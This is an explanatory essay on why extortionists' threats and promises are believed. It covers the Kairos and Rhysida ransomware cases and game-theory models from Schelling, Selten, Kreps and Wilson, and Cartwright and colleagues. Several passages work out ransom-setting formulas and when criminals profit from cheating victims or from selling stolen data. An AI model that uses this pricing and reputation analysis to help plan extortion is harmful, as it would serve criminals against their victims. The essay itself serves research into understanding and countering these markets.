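# Reputation for honouring deals in kidnapping, ransomware and cartels, and among AI agents

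## Why extortion needs a believable promise as well as a threat

Extortion means obtaining money or another concession by threatening harm. Its commercial forms include kidnapping for ransom, protection rackets and ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. When criminals practise extortion repeatedly, it becomes a coercive market, in which one side takes payment for withholding or undoing a harm it controls. No court will hear a victim who paid and got nothing, so economists have asked why anyone believes the extortionist. The same question arises when AI agents (language models that act over many steps, using tools or dealing with others) make threats and promises that nobody enforces.

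In May 2025, a group calling itself Kairos listed an American local government on its website of victims and claimed to hold about 1.6 million of its files. As far as anyone has established, Kairos had not locked any files, so all it could offer was a promise not to publish them. *US government body paid $1M in data-theft extortion* (Popa, 2026) reports that Rakesh Krishnan reconstructed the negotiation for Ransom-ISAC, an anti-ransomware organisation, from a leaked chat and the trail of the payment. Kairos opened at $3 million. The victim, which described itself as a small county with limited resources, offered $100,000, then $255,000, then $430,000. According to *U.S. Government Agency Paid $1M to Data Extortion Group Kairos* (Paganini, 2026), the group came down to $2 million, then threatened to publish the files unless it received $1 million by Friday. The county paid the $1 million on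 13 June, ten times its first offer.

In return it received a "proof of deletion", a long text file of file names. The list proves that Kairos once had the files. Kairos could have produced it by erasing one copy and keeping another, a weakness that Ransom-ISAC pointed out, according to SecurityWeek's *County Government Reportedly Paid $1 Million to Cyber Extortion Group*. (Clues in the chat point to Union County, Ohio, but neither the county nor Kairos has confirmed this.)

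Before paying, the county had to judge whether Kairos would really publish the data if refused, and whether it would really stay quiet if paid. Berlin's state government refused to pay in 2026 and found out within days whether its attackers would publish. *Berlin says it won't pay ransom after hackers steal government data* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the mayor announced the refusal in late August, while a ransomware group called Rhysida claimed the theft, offered the data at auction and started a countdown of about a week. *Rhysida Publishes Berlin Government Data After €2m Extortion Demand* (Coker, 2026) reported on 7 September that Rhysida had published the data, reportedly including highly sensitive emergency plans. The Ohio county would learn that Kairos had lied if the data leaked, but it can never confirm that Kairos deleted the data, however long the group stays quiet.

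### Schelling's argument

In the 1950s and 1960s, the American economist Thomas Schelling worked out why a threat needs a believable promise, mostly with nuclear strategy in mind. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), begins by distinguishing taking something from making someone hand it over. Kairos could copy files without anyone's consent, but to get a million dollars from a county treasury, it needed officials to decide to send the money. A threat gives victims a reason to comply only if they expect to be hurt if they refuse and spared if they comply.

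Every threat carries a promise, often unspoken, that complying will prevent the harm. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote that "One more step and I shoot" stops a man only if he also understands that stopping will save him. This is a deterrent threat, which demands that he stay put, and he has more reason to believe the promise with each minute he stands still and isn't shot. A compellent threat, which demands that the other side do something, is harder because the victim must act before finding out whether the demands will stop there. About the only advance evidence Schelling could think of was "a long past record of abiding by one's own verbal assurances". He added that ordinary blackmailers have the same trouble. Kidnappers and ransomware groups do too, since a ransom demand is compellent.

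A threat is a statement that harm will follow if the victim refuses a demand. An assurance is the accompanying promise that if the victim complies, the harm will not happen or the criminal will undo it. The credibility of each is the degree to which others expect the speaker to carry it out, and a criminal's threat can be credible when the assurance is not, or the reverse. A commitment is anything that makes a party carry out a stated action even when it would later prefer not to. Schelling's standard example is an army that burns the bridge behind it and so has to fight. A party's reputation is what others expect of it based on what they have learned about its past conduct. Reputation is one of several things that can work as a commitment, if the party would suffer enough later for breaking its word now.

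Lawful businesses can make believable promises because courts enforce them. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, pointed out that a corporation's "right" to be sued is valuable because it lets the corporation make promises that others will rely on. A kidnapper and his prisoner have no such power. Suppose the kidnapper has lost his nerve and would release the prisoner if he could trust him not to talk to the police. The prisoner would gladly swear to stay silent, but both know he would have no reason to keep his oath once free, so a bargain that both want falls through. Schelling's grim remedy is for the prisoner to confess to a crime of his own, or commit one in front of his captor, so that the captor has evidence to use against him if he talks.

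Schelling's examples of bargains that may fail because the parties cannot make enforceable promises include price agreements that the law will not uphold. Firms that secretly agree on prices or output form a collusive cartel, and with no court to enforce the deal, each has to trust the others not to undercut it. A drug cartel is a trafficking organisation and need not involve any agreement about prices, but it is relevant here because it may itself kidnap and extort.

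### The ransom game, played once

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal has copied a firm's files and demands 40. Publication would cost the firm 100. The two will never deal with each other again, and nobody else will learn how the affair ended. Once the firm has paid or refused, the criminal can delete the files, keep them secretly or publish them. Deleting them earns the criminal nothing. Keeping them is worth 5, because the criminal may find a buyer or the firm may pay a second time. Publishing them leaves the criminal worse off by 2, because it takes work and attracts police attention. If the criminal keeps the files, the firm faces an expected loss of 30, because they may still leak.

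| The firm | The criminal | Criminal's gain | Firm's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays | deletes | 40 | 40 |
| pays | keeps | 45 | 70 |
| pays | publishes | 38 | 140 |
| refuses | deletes | 0 | 0 |
| refuses | keeps | 5 | 30 |
| refuses | publishes | −2 | 100 |

Game theorists solve such a game by working backwards from the last move. The criminal does best by keeping the files whether the firm pays (45 rather than 40) or refuses (5 rather than −2), so neither the assurance nor the threat is believable. The firm can work this out in advance, so it refuses and loses 30 rather than 70. If the break-in cost the criminal more than 5, the crime leaves the criminal worse off.

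The ransom adds 40 to each of the criminal's three figures, so it cannot change which of them is largest. A criminal who cares only about what comes next will therefore make the same choice whether or not the money has already arrived.

Whether the threat or the promise is harder to believe depends on the crime. A kidnapper who can only release or kill the hostage will prefer one of the two whether or not the family has paid. If he would rather not commit murder, the family can believe his promise but should doubt his threat. If he is more afraid of leaving a witness, the reverse is true. In ransomware, the promise is harder to believe, because the files stay locked if the criminal does nothing, while helping the victim unlock them takes work.

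Even there the threat is shakier than it looks, as Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019) found in *To pay or not*, where they adapted a model of kidnapping by the economist Reinhard Selten. A victim need not refuse outright. She can offer a tenth of the demand, and a criminal who thinks only of money will take it, because something is better than nothing. Knowing this, she offers next to nothing. What rescues the criminal in the model is her fear of what Selten called irrational aggression, that the criminal may destroy the files over a low offer and lose money by it. Let W be what the files are worth to her, q the chance that the police catch the criminal and return the ransom, and a the chance, as she sees it, that an offer of zero gets the files destroyed. The most profitable demand is then

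D = a/(1 + a) × W/(1 − q).

If the files are worth 100 and there is effectively no policing, a victim who fears no aggression pays nothing. The criminal can get 20 if she thinks the chance of aggression is one in four, and about 33 if she thinks it is one in two.

That version of the model assumes that the criminal returns the files when paid. Cartwright and colleagues then allowed the criminal to keep the ransom without returning the files, and found that having this option can only hurt the criminal. If cheating saves the criminal more than a certain amount, victims expect it, nobody pays, and the attack is not worth making. That amount is tiny where the police catch few attackers, so even the effort saved by not helping a victim with decryption could be enough to make attacks unprofitable.

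### Why the trade exists anyway

Victims do pay, and most of those who pay for a key or a hostage get what they paid for. In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) examined 481 attacks on organisations and found that 119 victims paid. All but three of those received a decryption key, though some of the keys worked late or badly. The political economist Anja Shortland reports in *Kidnap* that 97.5% of kidnap victims whose cases go through specialist insurers come home alive. Something missing from the one-shot game must explain this, and there are at least five candidates.

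The obvious reason for criminals to keep their promises is that they extort more than once. Cartwright and Cartwright (2019) argue in *Ransomware and Reputation* that ransomware can last as a business only if criminals build a reputation for returning files, which is profitable when later victims learn how earlier ones fared. At least one victim has used this as leverage. According to Meurs and colleagues, a manufacturer that paid for three decryption keys in 2020 and received only one persuaded the attackers to send the other two by stressing what non-delivery would do to their reputation. But later victims get poor information about earlier cases. A forum post that reads "my files were destroyed" may come from someone who paid and was cheated or from someone who haggled too hard, and a criminal who wants to look fair to payers and ruthless to everyone else needs readers to be able to tell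 the difference.

Shortland instead emphasises private governance by about 20 underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, who keep kidnapping orderly by sharing information and procedures. This is third-party enforcement, in which someone outside the deal, such as an insurer, a mafia or a court, punishes cheats. A kidnapper under such a system doesn't need a public reputation, because the insurers remember him. If this explanation is right, hostages without insurance should fare worse wherever nothing else takes the insurers' place.

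The parties may also manage with very little trust if they can check the promise or split it into parts. Schelling imagined two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Neither dares to give the whole sum first, but if they take turns making small gifts, neither ever risks more than one of them. Ransomware groups do something that looks similar. In one chat, a group called Akira invited its victim to upload two or three locked files to prove that it could decrypt them. This test shows that the group has a working key, but it is no evidence that the group will send the key after being paid. A promise to delete stolen files is even harder to trust, because the victim can't test it. The nearest thing to paying in stages would be a monthly fee for as long as the files stay private, which is a form of protection money.

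Criminals may send the key simply because doing so takes no money or effort and withholding it would gain them nothing. Cartwright and Cartwright allow for this case but doubt that it is common, because a victim who cannot get the key to work will want help. The explanation also does not work for stolen data, which keep any resale value they had after the victim pays.

The last candidate is desperation, which could explain why victims pay but not why criminals deliver. A firm that values its locked files at 100 and faces a demand for 40 should pay if it thinks the chance of recovery is better than 40%. A firm that will close without its files may pay at much worse odds. Cartwright and Cartwright cite survey evidence that payers recovered their data about half the time, well below the rate in the police records, and remark that even this rate may tempt victims to take the chance. Payment is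 therefore weak evidence that victims trust the criminals.

Some people who deal with extortionists for a living doubt how often they kept their promises. Coveware, a firm that handles such incidents for victims, argues that nobody could ever verify the good conduct on which advisers based their advice to pay. Its main example, in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), is LockBit, a large ransomware group. When police took LockBit down in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. The high rate of delivery in the police records covers only decryption keys, and a victim who buys a key finds out within days whether it works. LockBit's victims had also paid for deletion, but they couldn't check whether it had happened until police gained access to the group's systems.

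## Game theory: when it pays a criminal to keep a promise

A criminal who expects more victims may gain by keeping his promise to the current one, provided later victims hear about it. Cartwright and Cartwright turned that idea into a model simple enough to work through by hand.

### When one breach ends all trust

Each round of the model has four stages. The criminal attacks a randomly chosen victim, who values her files at v. He knows how values vary across the population, but he doesn't know hers. He then demands a non-negotiable ransom r, and she pays or refuses. Finally, he returns the files or destroys them.

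Returning the files costs the criminal c, which covers matching the payment to the victim, sending the key and helping her use it. If she pays the ransom r and he returns the files, which are worth v to her, she ends up with v − r and he makes r − c. If she pays and he destroys the files, she loses both the files and the ransom, and he keeps all of r.

The game then repeats indefinitely, with a new victim each time. Victims care only about their own files and ignore the fact that paying encourages further attacks. Let q(r) be the share of victims who value their files at more than r. If they all trust the criminal, this is also the share who pay. (If they think he will deliver only half the time, only those who value their files at more than 2r will pay.)

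The criminal's discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much he values income from the next period's victim relative to income from the current one. A period is one attack, however long it takes.

Suppose that victims trust him until he cheats once, after which nobody ever pays him again. He has just received a ransom. By cheating he saves c. By delivering he keeps his future business, in which each attack has a chance q(r) of producing a payment and each payment leaves him r − c. The weights on those later attacks are δ, δ², δ³ and so on, which add up to δ/(1 − δ). Delivering is therefore worth it if

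q(r)(r − c) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ c,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ c / [q(r)(r − c) + c].

Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that q(v) = 1 − v. The criminal's average profit per attack is (1 − r)(r − c), which is highest at r = (1 + c)/2. If delivery costs 0.01, he should demand 0.505. Just under half of victims pay, he makes about 0.245 per attack, and the threshold for δ is about 0.04. The paper gives 0.02 because its illustration omits q(r) and so assumes every future victim pays. Cheating would make sense only if the criminal were almost indifferent to his next victim's money. If delivery costs 0.1, the best ransom is 0.55 and the threshold rises to about 0.33, which is still low.

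Victims in this model needn't be naive. In an appendix, Cartwright and Cartwright suppose that honouring a deal costs some criminals something and others nothing, and that victims can't tell them apart. If the criminals who bear a cost are patient, they honour every deal, and victims are right to trust every criminal. If they are impatient, they cheat the first victim who pays, and later victims learn from this which type they are. When honouring a deal costs every criminal something, it can also happen that victims rightly expect to be cheated and refuse to pay, so no criminal can build a good record.

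*Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) models the value of an attacker's reputation as a lump sum instead of a stream of future victims. It assigns a money value to the trust an attacker gains by releasing the files after payment and to the trust lost by deleting them. Where no reputation system works, both values are close to zero. The victim then refuses to pay and the attacker deletes the files, which is the only outcome in which both sides choose their best move at every step. Where the gain and the loss together exceed the cost of releasing the files, the attacker releases them after payment, so the victim pays any ransom she can afford that is below the value of her data.

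This follows almost directly from the assumption that trust is worth that much. Cartwright and Cartwright's formula lets us check this. If the cost of delivering once, c, is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a clean record is worth about 1.8, or 18 times that cost.

### What victims know about earlier victims

Those low thresholds depend on victims knowing which group broke a promise. If victims cannot tell groups apart, they judge each one by the average. A group that returns files then spends c and gains nothing, because its choice does not change what the next victim expects. Cartwright and Cartwright prove that such a group should never return anything. Since this is true of every group, victims who understand the situation stop paying and the trade collapses.

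There are many ransomware groups to tell apart. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025) reports that 85 extortion groups were active in the third quarter of 2025, a record at the time. The ten largest accounted for 56% of the victims that groups named publicly, down from 71% two quarters earlier. Black Kite, a company that tracks cyber risk, counted 146 active groups by June 2026, after 61 new ones had appeared in the year to March, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026).

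This pooling weakens the incentive to keep promises more for small groups than for large ones. Qilin, the most active group in Check Point's figures for that quarter, averaged 75 victims a month out of about 535. If victims looked only at the average, Qilin's conduct would account for about a seventh of it. A group with three victims a month would barely affect the average, so it could break its promises and still benefit from other groups keeping theirs.

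A group that returns files after payment therefore wants a name that victims can find in a search engine. It would benefit from driving out rivals who damage its reputation, while those rivals gain by imitating it. Cartwright and Cartwright name CryptoLocker and CryptoWall as early strains of ransomware with a good reputation for returning files, and WannaCry as one with a bad reputation. They suspect that about half of the payers in the survey recovered their data because some groups were building a reputation while others were exploiting one. The survey figure is also consistent with individual groups returning files about half the time.

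Real victims know only part of a criminal's history. In another version of the model, victims look at the last n people who paid and use the share who got their files back as an estimate of their own chance. If n is 1, a single broken promise ends the criminal's business, and the threshold is the same as before. Cartwright and Cartwright prove that if n is large, a criminal who discounts the future at all does better by cheating at least once than by never cheating.

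If victims look at a criminal's last n cases, one breach lowers what each victim will pay by a fraction 1/n until n more people have paid. The criminal loses 1/n of a ransom about n times, which adds up to about one whole ransom. A perfectly patient criminal would never give up a ransom to save the much smaller cost of delivery, but an impatient one might, because a large sample spreads the loss over a long time. For example, with a delivery cost of c = 0.1, a ransom of 0.55 and a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the formula in the paper's proof implies that cheating once is certain to be profitable when n is 50 or more.

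They also simulated the cases in between. Each run had 1,000 victims, who began by trusting the criminal completely and kept that belief until n people had paid. The criminal returned files with a fixed probability and adjusted his demand to his current reputation. When returning files cost him 0.01 and future profits were not discounted, his profit rose steadily with the probability of returning them, for every n they tried. When it cost 0.1 and the discount factor was 0.9, never returning files was the most profitable strategy for every n except 2. The criminal made his money while victims were still learning whether he returned files. The pattern was similar when victims began with half as much trust.

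No criminal in the simulations gained by delivering to some victims and cheating others. A criminal did best by always delivering or, if he was impatient, by never delivering. Cartwright and Cartwright therefore regard their result about occasional cheating as a very special case.

### Breaches that few people discover

In these models, every broken promise becomes public. That is a fair assumption when a criminal doesn't deliver a decryption key, although the victim may keep quiet about it. It is a poor assumption when the criminal promises to delete stolen data.

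The calculation that follows is the author's own. Let G be what a group gains by breaking one promise, and let m be the detection probability, the chance that the breach becomes known to future victims. If it does, the group loses all later income, which averages q·r per attack. If it doesn't, business goes on as before. Honesty pays when m × q·r × δ/(1 − δ) is at least G, which means

δ ≥ G / (m·q·r + G).

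Suppose the ransom is 0.5 and half of victims pay, so q·r is 0.25. Suppose also that G is 0.2, perhaps because the criminal can sell a copy of the customer database.

| Chance that a breach becomes known (m) | Lowest discount factor at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 |

A group that values its next attack at 90% of the current one would keep a promise that everybody can check, but would break the same promise if only one breach in twenty came to light. The same group can therefore be reliable about handing over decryption keys and unreliable about deleting stolen data.

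Zhang and colleagues suggest that a blockchain, a public authority or an insurer could keep an accurate record of how attackers behave. Such a record could show whether a decryption key worked, but not whether a group had kept a second copy of the data.

### Groups that may not last

A group that may be shut down before its next attack has less reason to protect its reputation, because it may never earn the income that reputation would bring. If it has a 90% chance of surviving until the next attack, its discount factor is at most 0.9, however patient its members are.

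Groups have been disappearing faster. Black Kite's *Threat Actors Surge* compares groups first seen between April and September 2025 with those first seen in the same months of 2024. Over observation windows of equal length, the median lifetime fell from 12.8 months to 4.9. To use these figures in the model, one has to convert months into attacks. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* followed more than 70 leak sites, where groups name their victims, and counted an average of 707 new victims a month, or roughly ten per site. The true number of attacks is probably higher, since a victim who pays quickly may never be listed.

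The rest is again the author's own arithmetic, and it assumes that a group's risk of closing is the same every month. A median lifetime of 4.9 months means a 13% risk of closing in any month. For a group with ten victims a month, the risk of closing between one victim and the next is about 1.4%, so its discount factor can be as high as 0.986. With a median lifetime of 12.8 months, it can be as high as 0.995. Both are far above the thresholds of 0.04 and 0.33 for returning files, so a short life alone gives a busy group no reason to withhold keys if future victims would hear about it.

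A short lifetime matters more when few breaches become known. With the same gain of 0.2 as before, a group with ten victims a month and the longer lifetime keeps its promises if at least 0.4% of breaches come to light. With the shorter lifetime, the threshold is 1.1%. It is much higher for small groups. Outside the ten largest, the groups that Check Point counted in late 2025 had about three listed victims a month each. At that rate, the threshold for a group with the shorter lifetime is 4%, and with one victim a month it is 12%.

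Cartwright and Cartwright describe a discount factor of 0.9 as very short-sighted. That is true for a group that attacks every three days, but a group with one victim a month and a median lifetime of 4.9 months has a discount factor below 0.9. Such a group may earn more by cheating from the start, depending on how quickly victims learn. In Cartwright and Cartwright's simulation, when victims look at 100 earlier cases (n = 100) and delivery costs 0.1, a group that never delivers takes 0.55 from each of its first 100 payers and then nothing. An honest group earns about 0.20 per attack and needs some 270 attacks to catch up, which takes more than two years at ten attacks a month. If victims look at only ten earlier cases, the honest group catches up after 27 attacks.

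All of this assumes that the group doesn't foresee its own end. A group that has decided to close has no future income under that name to protect, so it should break any promise it would profit from breaking. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025* describes how RansomHub, then the dominant group, abruptly stopped operating in early April 2025 for unclear reasons. Its affiliates, the criminals who carried out attacks with its software and shared the ransoms, had been averaging around 75 listed victims a month. Many of them appear to have moved to Qilin. Anyone who had paid RansomHub in March to keep data private was then relying on people who no longer had that name to protect.

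Criminals can also change their name and keep operating. Ransomware families commonly rebrand, usually after a group disbands, according to *Showing the Receipts* (2024), a study of ransom payments. *Unveiling Dynamics and Patterns* (2024) cites an average lifespan of 70 days for ransomware strains in 2022, and adds that a new name helps attackers escape sanctions and unwanted attention.

A criminal group's name protects victims only if it would be expensive to replace. A cheap pseudonym, which its owner can replace at little cost, weakens the punishment for cheating. If a new name would earn 80% as much as the old one, exposure costs the group only a fifth of its future income. Even if cheating were always detected, the effect would then be the same as that of a detection probability of 0.2 in the table above.

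### When someone else will buy the data

The criminal in Cartwright and Cartwright's model has one source of income. *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* (Li and Liao, 2021) adds a second by letting him sell the data he steals. It compares this with ordinary ransomware, which only locks files, and with double extortion, in which the group also threatens to publish stolen copies.

A victim in their model pays if the ransom is no more than the value of her files times the chance of getting them back, plus the harm of a leak times the chance that payment prevents it. If the group can publish the data but not sell them, a leak after payment earns it nothing and makes later victims less willing to pay. The group therefore does best to publish the data if, and only if, the victim doesn't pay.

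A ransomware group that can sell stolen data has much less to lose when victims stop trusting it. Li and Liao simulated 30 victims, each facing a demand of 50, with the value of the files and the harm of a leak drawn at random between 0 and 100. With ordinary ransomware, a group that nobody trusted earned nothing and a group with a perfect reputation earned 675. When the group could sell data, it earned 1,018 with no reputation, all of it from sales, and 1,155 with a perfect reputation, which is only 13% more.

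The group could make even more money with an imperfect reputation. When it returned files half the time, its profit was 1,044.5 if it never sold the data of victims who paid, 1,349.7 if it sold it in 40% of cases, and 1,018 if it always did. At 40%, the number of victims who paid fell from 21 to 17, but income from the sales more than made up for the lost ransoms.

Li and Liao treat reputation as a fixed number that victims already know, and they leave out discounting and learning. Their 40% is the most profitable reputation to have, but they don't explain how a group would get it or what would stop the group from cheating more often than victims expect. The result also depends on a generous assumption that stolen data are worth as much to a buyer as the leak costs the victim. When Li and Liao set the average market value of the data at half the value that victims placed on their locked files,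 groups that never sold the data generally did better than groups that did.

### Why a good reputation fades

Some evidence about whether a group deleted stolen data reaches the public, but it is hard to interpret. A company's data may turn up for sale because the group broke its word, or because a different thief had stolen the data earlier. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied what happens to a reputation when evidence of behaviour is ambiguous.

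Their model has one long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones, much as a ransomware group meets its victims. The long-lived player may be a committed type, who always behaves the same way, or a normal type, who does whatever benefits it most. The others can't see its actions directly. They see only a signal that is more likely after some actions than after others, and any signal can follow any action.

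Cripps and colleagues prove that if the player is in fact normal, the others will eventually find out. This holds whenever the committed behaviour is something a normal player would not choose in a single encounter, such as keeping a promise to a stranger when the player would gain more by breaking it.

If a group has a strong reputation for keeping its promises, cheating once does that reputation little harm. As an invented example, suppose that a bad report follows 10% of cases when a group honours its promises and 40% when it cheats. Victims who think the group is equally likely to be one that always honours its promises or one that always cheats will lower their estimate that it is honest from 50% to 20% after one bad report. Victims who start out 99% sure that it is honest will lower their estimate only to 96%, because they will think the report was probably bad luck.

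A normal group will therefore cheat now and then, and bad reports will accumulate. Victims who began 99% sure that the group was committed would be only about 16% sure after 20 reports, eight of them bad. The group could avoid this only by behaving exactly like a committed one for ever. But if victims were convinced that it would, one more bad report would hardly affect their view, so the group would have no reason to resist the next temptation to cheat.

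This erosion need not happen when everyone can see what the player does. A single breach reveals that the player is the normal type and ends the trust, so the player has a reason to behave well indefinitely. The criminal in Cartwright and Cartwright's model keeps his reputation this way when one failure to return files ends his business.

Noise also limits what a patient player can earn. In one example from Cripps and colleagues, the player gets 2 per round if it honours the other side's trust, 3 if it abuses it, and 1 if the other side doesn't trust it and it would have cheated anyway. Suppose again that good reports follow 90% of honoured promises and 60% of broken ones. If everyone knows that the player is normal, it can average at most about 1.67 per round, however patient it is. The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had shown earlier that some doubt about whether the player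 is normal can raise its average close to 2. Cripps and colleagues accept that result, but show that the advantage lasts only for the early part of the relationship.

Trade can continue after a reputation is lost. Once others know a player is normal, they can still trust it to act on its own incentives, which in the example is enough to support some cooperation. The theorem also doesn't specify how soon the reputation is lost, so a group that closes after five months may do so well before its victims have seen enough to judge it.

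Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations last only if something keeps renewing people's doubt about what kind of player they are dealing with. In some economic models, the player's type occasionally changes at random, so old evidence gradually loses its value. A change of leadership or a new set of affiliates could have that effect in a ransomware group. Victims would then have reason to watch the group's recent cases closely, which would give the group reason to protect its reputation.

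## Game theory: when a threat will be carried out and when a victim can refuse

Once a victim has refused to pay, the criminal can't get her money by carrying out the threat. In the one-off ransom game, publishing the files lowered his payoff by 2. He can recover that loss only if later victims hear what happened to her and pay. But each of them can ask whether carrying out the threat will still be worth the loss to him if she refuses.

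### The chain-store problem

*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) illustrates this difficulty with a chain that has branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one does, the chain either starts a price war or shares the market. A price war costs the chain more than sharing would, but it might deter rivals in the remaining towns. An extortionist whose victim refuses to pay is like the chain when a rival opens a shop, and carrying out the threat is like starting a price war.

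Suppose everyone knows that a criminal will attack exactly 20 victims. When he reaches the twentieth, he has nobody left to frighten, so he won't go to the trouble of punishing her if she refuses. She knows this and refuses. Because the twentieth will refuse whatever happens to the nineteenth, punishing the nineteenth would achieve nothing either. The nineteenth knows this and refuses too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier victim, so the criminal never collects a ransom.

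Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, pointed out that this logic holds regardless of past behaviour. A victim who has watched the criminal punish everyone before her should still expect him to spare her. Selten himself found it more plausible that a real chain store would fight its early rivals, which is why he called the result a paradox.

### How a small doubt restores the threat

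The argument fails if victims are slightly unsure what the criminal wants. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) assumes that rivals see a small chance that the chain is a commitment type, which always fights because it benefits from fighting. An ordinary chain can then gain by acting like one.

In an extortion version of their example, the ransom is half as large as the harm, so a victim should refuse if she thinks the chance of harm is below 50%. Victims initially believe there is a 10% chance that the criminal is a commitment type, who carries out every threat. Otherwise he is an ordinary criminal, who would rather not carry them out.

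When three victims are left, an ordinary criminal carries out his threat one time in three. The criminal has a 0.1 chance of being committed, in which case he always carries it out, so the total chance of harm is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, and the victim refuses. If he harms her, the next victim uses Bayes' rule to update the chance that he is committed to 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

If an ordinary criminal always punished at this stage, the next victim would learn nothing from it. She would still think there was a 10% chance that he was committed, and she would refuse. If he never punished, a single punishment would convince her that he was committed, so he would have good reason to punish and pass as committed. If he punishes one time in three, a punishment raises her belief just enough to make her indifferent between refusing and giving in.

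| Victims left, including this one | Her belief that he is committed | Chance of harm if she refuses | Next victim's belief if he harms her | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 100% | 10% | pays |
| 4 | 10% | 80% | 12.5% | pays |
| 3 | 10% | 40% | 25% | refuses |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 50% | either |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | – | either |

The last two rows assume he has punished every refusal so far. If he ever spares someone who refused, every later victim knows he is ordinary and refuses too.

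With n victims left, a victim pays if she puts the probability that the criminal is committed to carrying out his threat above (ransom ÷ harm)ⁿ. When the ransom is half the harm, a probability of 1 in 1,000 is enough with ten victims left. A higher ransom requires more remaining victims, so if he demands 90% of the harm, the same probability is enough only when at least 66 are left.

An ordinary criminal will carry out a threat only if he also cares enough about future income. If the ransom is R times the cost of carrying it out, his discount factor must be above 1/(R + 1). For a ransom 20 times the cost of publishing stolen data, the threshold is about 0.05, as low as the lowest thresholds for keeping promises.

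Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result with a different model, in which fighting always loses the firm money in the town where it happens, but rivals suspect that the firm may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. They found that a reputation is worth more when the firm will face more rivals and when it cares more about the future. As the suspicion shrinks towards zero, the firm's reputation still keeps rivals out, and the firm hardly ever has to fight. Threats may therefore be carried out rarely because they work.

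The doubt can be about what other victims know rather than about the criminal. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that the chain may fight one rival to impress the others even if every rival knows it is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know.

Ransomware groups have a further advantage over Selten's chain, because nobody knows which victim will be their last. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, argue that a group can keep a reputation for toughness only while there are always more victims to come. A group that has decided to close has no reputational reason to carry out its threats or keep its promises.

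All these models assume that later victims see what happened to earlier ones. It is easier for them to see that a group has carried out a threat than that it has kept a promise to delete data, because the group publishes the files on its leak site, where everyone can see them. Mercy is also harder to see than a threat carried out. If a group quietly spares a small firm that refused to pay, other victims may never learn that it attacked the firm.

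### Selten's model of kidnapping

In 1977, Selten published a model of a single kidnapping in which the ransom depends on the risk that the kidnapper will act against his own interests. Cartwright and colleagues adapted it to derive their ransom formula. The kidnapper demands D and the family offers C. If C is less than D, he may kill the hostage in anger, with probability a(1 − C/D). This probability is a if the family offers nothing, and it falls steadily to zero as the offer approaches the demand. If he stays calm, he takes the money, because killing the hostage would gain him nothing and would mean a heavier sentence if the police caught him.

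Let W be the value in money that the family places on the hostage's life, and leave the police aside for now. When the offer is close to the full demand D, adding one dollar lowers the chance of a killing by a/D, which is worth aW/D to the family. It also costs them 1 + a dollars, where the 1 is the added dollar and the a arises because they are slightly more likely to end up paying. They therefore pay in full as long as aW/D is at least 1 + a, which means that D is at most aW/(1 + a).

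If W is 100 and a is one half, the family will pay any demand up to 33 in full. If the kidnapper asks for 60, they offer 20 and accept a one-in-three chance that he kills the hostage, so he collects about 13 on average. If he asks for 100, they offer nothing. His best demand is therefore 33, which they pay, and he releases the hostage. The risk of an irrational killing determines this price, even though no killing happens when the family pays in full.

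In this model, policing raises the ransom demand, because the family may get the money back, but the kidnapper keeps no more on average. Policing therefore deters him only through the punishment he expects, and he does not kidnap anyone if that punishment is greater than aW/(1 + a).

Selten assumed that kidnappers are sometimes irrational. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) gives ransomware groups a reason to act that way, because a group that accepts low offers will receive only low offers. It also allows for more aggressive groups. In Selten's model, a is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so without policing the ransom is never more than half of W. In the ransomware model, the group accepts an offer with probability (C/D)ᵃ, where a can be any positive number. If the decryption key is sure to work, the victim still pays any demand up to aW/(1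 + a) in full, but this limit rises to 90% of W when a = 9.

Ryan and colleagues call such aggression a double-edged sword, and their formula shows why. Suppose a group thinks the files are worth 100 when they are worth only 60. With a = 9, it demands 90, the victim offers 54, and there is a 1% probability that the group accepts. A milder group making the same mistake, with a = 1, demands 50, the victim offers 30, and the probability of acceptance is 60%. Extreme aggression is profitable only if the group knows fairly accurately how much the victim can bear to pay.

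### When the two reputations collide

In principle, a criminal can have a reputation both for carrying out threats and for keeping promises. Cartwright and colleagues call this being tough but fair, and they extend Selten's formula to show that he needs both. If e is the chance that a victim who pays still loses her files, the most he can demand, ignoring the police, is

D = a/(1 + a) × (1 − e) × W.

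If he harms a victim who paid, e rises, and if he spares one who refused, a falls. Both mistakes lower the price.

The two reputations conflict when reports of destroyed files don't show whether the victim had paid, because such reports make the group look both tougher and less reliable. Suppose they raise a from a quarter to a half. If victims were certain to get their files back after paying, this would raise the ransom from 20% of W to 33%. But if the reports also cut victims' confidence in getting their files back from 95% to 57%, the group can demand only 19% of W, the same as before.

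Discounts can also reduce a criminal's income, even when they persuade more victims to pay. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues surveyed 149 people at a university celebration day about the value of their computer files. Based on the compensation they said they would want for losing all their files, a criminal charging every victim the same ransom would earn the most at about £950. Only about 10% would pay that, for an average of £99 per victim. At £150, more than 40% would pay, but the average would be only about £60.

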